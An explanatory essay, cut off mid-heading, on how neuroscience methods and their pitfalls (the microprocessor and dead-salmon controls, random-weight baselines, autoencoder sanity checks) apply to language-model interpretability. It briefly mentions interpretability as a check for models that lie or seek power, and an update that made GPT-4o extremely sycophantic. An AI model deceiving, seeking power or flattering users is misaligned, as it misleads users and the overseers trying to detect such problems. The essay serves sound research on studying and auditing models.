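# Brain-imaging methods applied to language models, and what single cases can show

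## What can be measured in a brain and in a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program predicts its training text well. Reading these numbers directly doesn't explain how the model works. Interpretability is the field that studies how they produce the model's answers, and many of its methods resemble those of neuroscience. Researchers record activity inside a model while it processes a sentence, switch parts of it off, force other parts on, and map how the parts influence each other.

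Neuroscientists have been doing the same to brains for much longer, with far worse access, and have often misread their results. Whether their methods and mistakes carry over to models depends on what each instrument measures.

### Methods for studying a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which produces the familiar pictures of brains with coloured patches, measures the activity of nerve cells indirectly, by detecting changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, extra oxygenated blood usually flows in, and the scanner picks up the change because blood with and without oxygen differs magnetically. The signal peaks about four to five seconds after the stimulus, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. By comparison, a neuron's electrical pulse, or spike, lasts about a thousandth of a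 second.

The signal is also an average across a voxel, a small block of tissue usually a few millimetres wide. According to *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres contains roughly 16,000 to 24,000 neurons. At that density, a cube three millimetres wide contains more than 400,000. In a simple design described in *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, a volunteer lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds and lies still again. Software then compares the signal during task and rest in each voxel, and colours the voxels where it was stronger during the task.

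A coloured voxel in an fMRI image gives limited information about what the neurons there are doing. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) reviewed experiments on monkeys that combined scanning with electrode recordings. In some cases, the blood signal stayed as strong as ever when the neurons did not spike at all. The signal followed the input to a region, and the processing within it, more closely than the region's output. It can also rise when excitation and inhibition increase together and the net output does not change. Logothetis does not expect better scanners to fix this, because the limits come from the brain's own circuitry.

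The link between blood and brain activity may be looser still. Samira Epp, Valentin Riedl and their colleagues measured oxygen consumption directly in more than 40 people who did mental arithmetic or recalled their own past. A higher fMRI signal went with lower activity in around 40 percent of cases, according to the Technical University of Munich's *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025). Some regions met their extra demand by taking more oxygen from an unchanged blood supply. The 40 percent is not a general error rate for fMRI, because it comes from one study with a new technique, and oxygen use is itself an indirect measure of what neurons compute.

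Electrodes avoid the averaging but record very few cells. Single-cell recording led to some of neuroscience's best-known discoveries, including cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in the hippocampus that respond to an animal's location, and one human neuron that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) surveys these discoveries alongside their counterparts in AI.

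In decoding, researchers train a simple classifier to guess what a person saw or did from a whole pattern of brain activity, rather than studying what a cell responds to. If the guesses beat chance, the activity contains that information, but the brain may not use it. The classifier may rely on something that is only correlated with the property of interest, and in mice researchers can decode many kinds of information from populations all over the brain. He et al. quote the neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation".

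Finding out what a brain region is needed for requires interfering with it. Researchers study people whose brains were damaged by strokes or injuries, and they damage regions deliberately in animals. The strongest evidence is a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs reading, for example, but spares arithmetic, while damage to region B impairs arithmetic but spares reading. If researchers saw only the first half of that pattern, arithmetic might simply be the easier task, and so more likely to survive any kind of damage. Researchers can also briefly disrupt a patch of human cortex with magnetic pulses through the skull. In animals, they can use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, to turn those neurons on or off.

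Finally, the wiring diagram, or connectome, can be measured. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

### What there is to measure in a language model

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that researchers still use because it is easy to handle, the list has 768 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in this case. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back on. If h is the list at one token's position, a layer does this:

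h → h + attention(h and the lists at earlier positions)

h → h + MLP(h)

The running total h is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions. In "The capital of France is", for example, it can carry information from the position of "France" to the position of "is". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in h, passes it through a fixed curve that flattens negative values to about zero, and adds an amount proportional to the result back into the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final h into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

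Researchers record a language model's activations, the numbers that each part computes on a given input. The activations change from one sentence to the next, while the weights stay the same.

Some neurons in language models stand for one thing, but researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that the great majority respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, as Amodei, who heads the company, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's activity that stands for one concept.

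For example, two neurons can store three concepts if each concept has its own direction: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). We check for a concept by multiplying the neurons' activity by the concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. When only A is present, the checks for A, B and C give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so discarding the negative values correctly leaves only A. But the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. The method also depends on concepts rarely occurring together. When A and B are both present, their checks each give only 0.5, and when all three are present, the directions cancel and every check gives 0.

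Neuroscientists also find cells of this kind in the brain. They call this property mixed selectivity and tend to see it as a source of flexibility. Interpretability researchers mostly consider it a nuisance in language models. Their main remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a very large dictionary. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

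### Which method corresponds to which

| In a brain | In a language model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recording with fMRI or electrodes | Reading activations | A voxel blurs thousands of cells over seconds. An activation is an exact number, but it belongs to no region of space. |
| Decoding | Probe: a simple classifier that reads a property from activations | Hardly at all. The information may be present and unused in both. In a model it is easier to check. |
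| Lesion | Ablation: switching off part of a model | A lesion is lasting and has ragged edges. An ablation is exact and reversible, but the experimenter must choose what to put in the gap. |
| Stimulation | Steering: turning a feature up or down | A magnetic pulse drives a mixed crowd of cells. Steering drives one chosen direction, sometimes much harder than ordinary text ever would. |
| Wiring diagram | Circuit: connected parts said to carry out one behaviour | A connectome is a list of physical connections. A circuit is a researcher's claim about which connections matter. |

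The neurons in a language model's layer have no spatial arrangement. Shuffling them along with their weights would not change what the model computes, so any "region" in a language model is a group that somebody has selected. The units in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, do have neighbours because they form maps of the image. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* describes a simulation that used this arrangement. Researchers treated AlexNet as a brain and averaged neighbouring units to compute what an fMRI scanner would have recorded from it.

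Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero can give misleading results. If the neuron's activation is normally near 5 on all text, zero puts the model in a state it has never been in, and that unfamiliar state may cause the harm, rather than the lost information. Researchers therefore also use the neuron's average value, add random noise, or paste in the activation from a different sentence, and these choices can give different answers. He and colleagues add that when one part is removed, others may compensate, so an important part can look unimportant. Pasting in activations from another input is the most informative of these interventions, and neuroscientists can rarely do anything like it. Even so, a successful swap shows only that changing a part is enough to change the output. The model might also have been able to produce that output in another way.

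### Why models should be easier

The best statement of the optimistic case is Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists six advantages that he has over a neuroscientist:

- He can record every neuron on as many inputs as he likes, without noise or fatigue, and go back to the same unchanged neurons later.
- He has the weights, whereas even a complete connectome would leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits.
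- Image networks reuse the same weights across the picture, which leaves few distinct neurons to study: about 1,000 for early vision in the network InceptionV1, against some 150 million neurons in the primary visual cortex of a human.
- He can build an input from scratch to excite a neuron as much as possible, and so separate what drives it from what merely accompanies it.
- He can ablate, activate or rewrite any part.
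- Colleagues elsewhere can study the very same network, down to a particular neuron that detects cars.

To establish cause and effect, it matters most that researchers can both repeat a language model's run exactly and change a single activation. They can run the model on "The capital of France is", run it again with one activation altered, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. Neuroscientists cannot make the same comparison in a brain, because it is never in exactly the same state twice.

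Olah drew his examples from image networks, though, and not everything on his list applies as well to language models. Even GPT-2 small has almost 37,000 MLP neurons. Words can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can, so it is much harder to construct the input that most strongly activates a neuron. Researchers can share a model only if its owner releases the weights. Superposition is the most serious problem, because even perfect recordings of every neuron are worth less if the neuron is the wrong unit to study. The dictionaries that replace neurons require a further training run and have errors and gaps of their own.

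Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, observes that a decade of major advances in recording brains has not produced a theory of how their computation leads to intelligent behaviour, which is a warning for research on language models. An optimist can fairly reply that those recordings still cover a small fraction of any mammal's brain, and that nobody has tried neuroscience with everything in the brain visible.

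### The comparison with an MRI scan

Amodei's essay popularized a medical version of the analogy. He wants "a true 'MRI for AI'", a checkup that would very probably reveal a model's weaknesses, including any tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would repeat it after each treatment, as a doctor does. He said Anthropic aims by 2027 to have interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems". Fortune (2025) used the research version, comparing Anthropic's tool for tracing a model's steps to the fMRI scans that show which brain regions seem most involved in a task.

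Both comparisons understate how much access researchers have to a language model. Amodei's example of an intervention is "Golden Gate Claude", a model in which Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. No scanner can intervene in a brain this way. But the medical comparison overstates how well researchers can interpret what they measure. A radiologist can call a scan clear because doctors have compared many thousands of scans with what surgery or autopsy later found, and no such archive exists for deception in language models.

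### Borrowing the frameworks as well as the tools

Two groups argued in 2024 that interpretability had adopted neuroscience's tools without the discipline neuroscientists had learned to apply when using them. Both start from the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. One group, He and colleagues, illustrates the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it adds the rightmost digits first and carries. At the level of implementation, it does this with cogs or silicon. They find that most interpretability research sits at the lowest level. For instance, researchers look for the parts of a model responsible for deception before anyone has settled which behaviour would count as deceiving.

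Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that finding a part that affects a behaviour does not yet explain the behaviour. Their running example is factual recall. They define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and recall as supplying the attribute when given the subject and relation. A candidate algorithm raises the score of every attribute linked to France, does the same for everything that is a capital, combines the scores and picks the attribute with the highest result. The next level down describes the basic operations, here a memory that detects a pattern and returns what goes with it, and the lowest level describes the layers that might carry them out. Each level limits what can be true at the others. Vilas and colleagues also recommend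 severe tests, which would probably show a hypothesis to be false if it were.

There is evidence that skipping the upper levels does harm. Researchers had located layers in a GPT model that carry factual information, and the natural next step was to edit facts in those layers. But a later study, which Vilas and colleagues cite, found that knowing where the information was did not lead to effective editing.

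Olah's research programme works from the bottom up, on the view that theories formed in advance mislead. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* offers a rival analogy, comparing the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where everything needed is in the file. Some neuroscientists share the worry about theory. György Buzsáki argues for starting with the hardware because words like "memory" come from folk psychology and may correspond to nothing in the brain. Vilas and colleagues answer that nobody starts without assumptions, since someone has to choose which parts to examine and on which inputs, and that unstated assumptions are the hardest to test. They seem right about this, which is a reason to state the assumptions, but it doesn't prove that work from the bottom up must fail.

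Researchers can measure a language model exactly and still make at least three mistaken inferences. They may misjudge a part's function from its pattern of activity or from the harm that ablating it does. They may conclude too much about the model's general behaviour from a mechanism found on one prompt, when the model could use a different mechanism on the next. They may also conclude that the model has no feature for deception because a search found none, but only 30 million features are known out of a possible billion, so one could be among the rest.

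## Two control experiments: a computer chip and a dead salmon

When researchers use these methods on a brain or a language model, they usually can't check the result, because nobody knows the right answer. But they can test the methods on something where the answer is known. Neuroscientists have done this in two famous experiments. In one, researchers tested whether the standard methods would reveal how a computer chip works, using a chip that engineers understand completely. In the other, researchers scanned a dead salmon to see if the methods would report brain activity. Interpretability researchers have since run their own versions of both.

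### Studying a computer chip as if it were a brain

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and an almost identical chip ran the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) connect. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a simulation based on this wiring diagram. The simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and they treated the three games as three behaviours of an animal. They could record every transistor and interfere with any of them, so they had roughly the access to their chip that Olah has to a neural network.

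They also knew what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, such as "add the number in register A to the number in register B" (a register stores one number). It decodes the instruction, which switches on the parts needed to carry it out, and then fetches the next one. A row of one-bit adders does the addition. Each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. An engineer can explain the chip at any of these levels and show how each level produces the one above it.

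Jonas and Kording began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each of three games still got as far as drawing its first picture. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, for 1,560 all three games failed, and for 186 exactly one game failed. Those 186 transistors do simple jobs such as adding, and one game happened to need a particular part while starting up when the others did not. Jonas and Kording expect that the pattern would not carry over to other games. A researcher who saw the same pattern in brain cells might wrongly conclude that some cells were for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders.

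This result should worry anyone who relies on double dissociations. Damaging one transistor stops Donkey Kong but spares Space Invaders, and damaging another does the reverse. This shows that the two games depend on different parts of the chip, but not that either part is specialised for a game.

Neuroscientists often describe a cell with a tuning curve, which plots how much it fires against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording next did the same for each transistor, comparing how often it switched on with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper displays five of them, and none is directly involved in setting the brightness of a pixel. The tuning probably arises because the games go through stages. A transistor that is busy during a stage when the screen happens to be bright will look as if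 it responds to brightness.

The connectivity analysis did a little better. Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over patches of the chip, much as an fMRI scanner averages over tissue, and applied a method called Granger causality. It counts patch X as influencing patch Y if the past activity of both patches predicts Y's future activity better than Y's past activity alone. The method correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A researcher who didn't already know the chip couldn't have told which results were right.

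They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components and compared these with 25 signals known to exist in the chip. Some components matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding a clock is still far from discovering that the chip fetches and carries out instructions. The complete wiring diagram didn't explain the chip either. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several "types" by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type.

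Jonas and Kording give several reasons for the failure. They simulated only the start of each game, and even that involves many different computations at once. If they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, the lesion results would have been more meaningful. They used no method for finding organisation in levels. They also deliberately worked without a theory. Knowing that processors contain adders would have let them search for one.

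### Is the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are slower than chips, far more parallel and the product of evolution, and that a typical neuron has vastly more inputs than a transistor. They don't think these differences make the methods reliable for brains. Like a chip, a brain contains many parts whose inputs and outputs can switch, and it has rhythms that may or may not matter to the computation, so researchers could make the same mistakes with brains.

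*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, offers a better version of the objection. Engineers build computers in sealed layers. A game's programmer doesn't need to think about transistors, and the transistors' designers weren't thinking about the game, so comparing transistors with what happens on the screen was always likely to be pointless. Brains and trained networks don't have sealed layers. Learning changes their connections gradually, according to how well the whole system performs, and the essay suggests that this ties the internal parts more closely to things in the outside world. That would explain why neuroscientists have found cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston, and why interpretability researchers have found millions of features with a recognisable meaning.

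The explanation is plausible, but the number of recognisable features is weak evidence for it. The chip also had units with recognisable tuning, and we know that tuning was misleading only because we know how the chip works. Steering is better evidence. If flipping a transistor had reliably made the screen brighter, the transistor's tuning would have been much harder to dismiss.

The other objection is that the methods have improved since 2017. Jonas and Kording used techniques that graduate students learn, and they acknowledged that newer ones might do better. Researchers can also fix the problem of mixed behaviours in a language model by writing a prompt that requires one particular operation. So the fair test today is to run a modern method on a mechanism that researchers already know in a language model.

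### Looking for a known mechanism in GPT-2

The interpretability company Goodfire did this with GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 11. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had worked out much of how it does so. Certain MLP neurons together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of years after it.

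Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to the same task. The researchers trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This one had 589,824 features across the twelve layers. They used it to draw an attribution graph for the prompt about 1711, a diagram of which active features influenced which others. They then picked the features with the most influence on the answer and ran about a hundred versions of the prompt, with different starting years, to see what each feature did.

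Much of the result was what the researchers had hoped for. The graph showed a dense flow from the final digits of "1711" to the position where the model makes its prediction. The most influential features favoured larger numbers, and a few did so in prices and percentages as well as dates. The researchers got these results without the laborious interventions the original study had needed.

The details fit less well. The researchers calculated that the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 as an answer to 90. Yet in ordinary text it fires just before the largest year in a passage, even when the year is in Roman numerals, as a "greater than" feature would. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. A third, which ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers,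 the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth, unlike anything found in the earlier study, favoured even numbers after odd ones and fired in ordinary text before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

Goodfire offers two possible explanations. The calculation measures each feature alone, although the features work together in the model. Also, all the features came from one prompt, whereas Hanna and his colleagues had combined many, so using more prompts might remove some of the clutter. The result is much better than the one from the chip, because the method found parts that do matter to the task. But someone who had never heard of the 2023 study probably would not have reached the same simple account from these features. The comparison is also less secure than the one with the chip, because engineers designed the 6502 and know what is in it, while the "known" mechanism in GPT-2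 comes from another interpretability study, which could be wrong where the two disagree.

### Are language models too complex to explain?

Some critics think that no improvement in method will be enough. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Hiscott make this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could really capture how the model behaves, they argue, a vastly smaller model would have been enough. Any short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the cases that matter for safety.

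Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field's record is poor. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in a single task, and their explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems instead of individual molecules. Their preferred method finds patterns across many neurons that correlate with a property such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

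Christopher Potts of Stanford University answers this kind of scepticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and biologists haven't given up. If present methods are inadequate, he says, researchers should find better ones. He concedes more to the sceptics on safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

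The chip poses a problem for both sides. The methods failed on it even though it is closed and deterministic and people designed every part of it, so Potts's reason for optimism can't be sufficient. That reason also applies less well to a language model, because people design its architecture and training procedure but not its weights. But an engineer can give a good explanation of the processor's basic cycle in a paragraph, even though nobody could rebuild the chip from it. The compression argument counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of how GPT-2 chooses a year after 1711. Whether many such explanations would together be useful for safety is a separate question, and the critics' point about unusual cases still applies there.

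### A dead salmon in a scanner

The chip experiment was about missing a mechanism that exists, and the salmon experiment was about the opposite error of detecting one that doesn't. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. They then ran the standard voxel-by-voxel comparison of task and rest.

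Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significantly more active during the photographs, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. The threshold for significance was p < 0.001. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect.

The trouble is how many tests there were. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 neurons in a language model for a connection with positive or negative sentiment, none of them has any, and the threshold is p below 0.05. Each neuron has a 5 percent chance of passing anyway, so the researcher should expect

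1,000 × 0.05 = 50

false findings. Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 neurons really do respond to sentiment and the test catches them all. The other 980 produce about 49 false findings, so roughly 70 percent of the neurons on the researcher's list don't belong there, and nothing about them looks suspicious.

For the salmon, the expected number of false positives was 8,064 × 0.001, or about 8. Bennett and colleagues found twice as many, which is not very surprising because the software smooths the images. Smoothing spreads noise over neighbouring voxels, so false positives tend to occur in clumps. For the same reason, requiring several adjacent voxels to pass the test together, as many researchers did, doesn't help very much.

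The simplest standard correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 neurons, each would have to reach p below 0.00005, and the expected number of false findings falls from 50 to 0.05. However, the test will then miss many real but modest effects. A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. Bennett and colleagues applied one correction that limits the chance of any false positive and another that limits the false discovery rate. The salmon's active voxels all disappeared under both, even when the researchers relaxed the limits to 25 percent.

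Corrections for multiple comparisons were textbook statistics in 2009, and every major fMRI software package included them, but many researchers didn't use them. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 74 percent of 260 relevant papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 presenters had. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

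Interpretability allows many more tests than the salmon study did. Anthropic found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. If someone tested each one for a link with some property, using the salmon study's threshold of 0.001, about 30,000 would pass by chance.

### A language model that has learned nothing

The counterpart of a dead salmon is a language model with random weights. It has the full architecture but has had no training, so it has learned nothing about language. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) randomized all the weights of BERT, an older language model from Google, and gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each sentence, then looked for sentiment in two ways.

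In the first, the researchers took the main directions of variation in each layer's activations and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some did, at p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, to imitate the salmon study, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant with it.

In the second, they trained a probe to tell positive from negative reviews using the random network's activations. The probe did better on new sentences than one would expect with a random network. This result is harder to deal with because it isn't a fluke of running many tests. The salmon's apparent response to the photographs was noise in the scanner, whereas a random BERT does react to its input. The word "awful" produces the same arbitrary numbers whenever it appears, so the average for a sentence still carries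 some trace of which words were in it. The probe can learn that the trace of "awful" goes with negative reviews. The activations do contain this information, but it was already in the text, and the network has done nothing useful with it.

So a probe that beats guessing tells us little about what a model has learned. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing it with a better baseline. Give the same architecture new random weights, run the entire analysis again, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. The p-value is then

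p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If none of the 100 random networks does as well as the trained model, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the result is not evidence of anything the model learned. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p just under 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained model. Neuroscientists can't make this comparison because living brains with random wiring aren't available.

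Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three published kinds of finding, with different outcomes:

- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random networks, although the later layers were tending that way.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes for whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on also worked in every layer of BERT. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.
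- **Geography.** Other researchers had reported that a language model's activations encode where places are on the map. In the small model Pythia-160m, probes could already recover some of this from the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens before the first layer (they explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude). Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced the figure to about 38 percent. The trained layers improved on the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was far too large to be chance.

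The geography result shows that the test doesn't reject everything. It also separates what the embeddings contain from what the later layers add, because here the researchers randomised only the layers and kept the trained embeddings. The sentiment result leaves open whether BERT represents sentiment. It shows only that this sort of probe, used on averaged activations and 1,000 sentences, can't demonstrate that it does.

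### Do better tools pass the same test?

Newer tools than probes may also do poorly on random networks. Image researchers had an early warning of this from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that in one study, these maps barely changed when the researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.

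Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, some trained and some with random weights. An autoencoder learns too many features for people to check by hand, so researchers usually have another language model do it. That model is given passages where a feature fires, writes a description such as "words about the sea", and then uses the description to predict where the feature fires in other passages. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature's interpretability score.

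In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially with larger models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced the embeddings with fresh noise each time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice. The scores then fell to about the level of guessing, so the earlier scores weren't meaningless. This suggests that much of what the autoencoders found was in the text, where certain words turn up in certain places, and that a random network preserves this pattern.

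Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what made the features fire. In random models, features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, in early and late layers alike. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The usual score doesn't measure this difference. Heap and colleagues also acknowledge that one could argue the autoencoder made no mistake, since a random network does carry information about single words and the features describe it correctly. Even so, a high score wouldn't prove that the network had learned anything.

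Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of control, the chip's and the salmon's, on sparse autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves, packed into 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time, and tested whether four leading kinds of autoencoder could recover the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Almost all the features they recovered were the most common ones.

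For the other control, they trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. If the usual scores depended on learning the right features, these restricted versions should have scored far lower than fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of changing one fact in the model without disturbing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. One of the three restrictions does leave some room for learning, since it lets each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. Even so, an autoencoder can evidently score well without having found the features that the model uses.

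### When any explanation fits

Methods that intervene in a model ought to be safer, since they test what the activity does. In causal abstraction, one of the most rigorous, the researcher writes down a simple algorithm and tests whether the network carries it out. For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A possible algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and outputs the other person's name. To test it, the researcher takes the value of this variable from a different sentence and pastes it in. If this changes the algorithm's answer to "Kristi", the network's answer should change too.

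To paste the variable, the researcher has to know how the network stores it. Another program, the alignment map, converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable, and converts everything back after the swap. The researcher trains the map until as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect, then tests it on new sentences.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that performs a task can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for that task. With a sufficiently complicated map, they also got a perfect score on the mango task from Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The reason is probably much the same as with the probes. A random network still carries the whole sentence in scrambled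 form, and a powerful map can unscramble it, identify who is giving to whom and produce activations that lead to the desired answer. The map, rather than the network, is then performing the task.

When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations, only the fully trained model scored close to perfect. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always. So far the assumption seems to have caused few problems. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find one.

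This is why Méloux and colleagues call their own test "a low bar". A finding that beats a hundred random networks probably reflects something the model learned, but several incompatible explanations may all beat them. Statisticians would say the test doesn't establish identifiability, which means that the evidence is sufficient to single out one explanation. More data of the same kind won't help if every explanation predicts the same data.

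Their example is a network small enough that we can follow every step. The input X is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if A or B (or both) is 1. The output therefore always equals the input, and the path through either A or B is enough on its own to produce it.

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know this looks for the circuit by ablation, setting units to 0. The network still works perfectly with B switched off, so A seems to be the whole circuit. Another researcher switches off A first and concludes that the circuit is B. Both have done the experiment correctly. A third notices that removing either unit alone changes nothing and might conclude that neither matters. Real models behave similarly when other parts compensate for an ablated one.

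It's natural to want the simplest explanation that fits, but here that doesn't settle anything, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple. What does settle it is a different experiment. Keep the input at 0 and force one of the units to 1:

| Explanation | Output in normal use | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone is the circuit | same as input | 1 | 0 |
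| B alone is the circuit | same as input | 0 | 1 |
| A and B both belong to it | same as input | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | same as input | 1 | 1 |

In normal use, all three explanations are right every time, but forcing the values rules out the first two. Setting A to 1 is the same as copying in its activation from a run where the input was 1, so this is a small swapping experiment. It supports the optimists, because it shows that full access to a system can let us answer a question we otherwise couldn't.

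But choosing the right swap was easy here because we knew about both paths. In a large model, a backup path may be active on only some prompts, and no one knows in advance which swaps will expose it. Méloux and colleagues recommend that, until someone finds those swaps, researchers report every explanation that fits the evidence. With only the ablation results for the small network, they would report that either path is sufficient and that the evidence doesn't show whether the network uses one or both.

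## Locating a language network in models, and damaging it

Neuroscientists have a standard test for finding the parts of a person's brain that process language. Researchers have run almost the same test on language models, using the same sentences, and then damaged the parts it identified. Because these experiments transfer a brain-imaging method so directly, they are a good way to see how much a pattern of activity reveals about function.

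### The localiser in people

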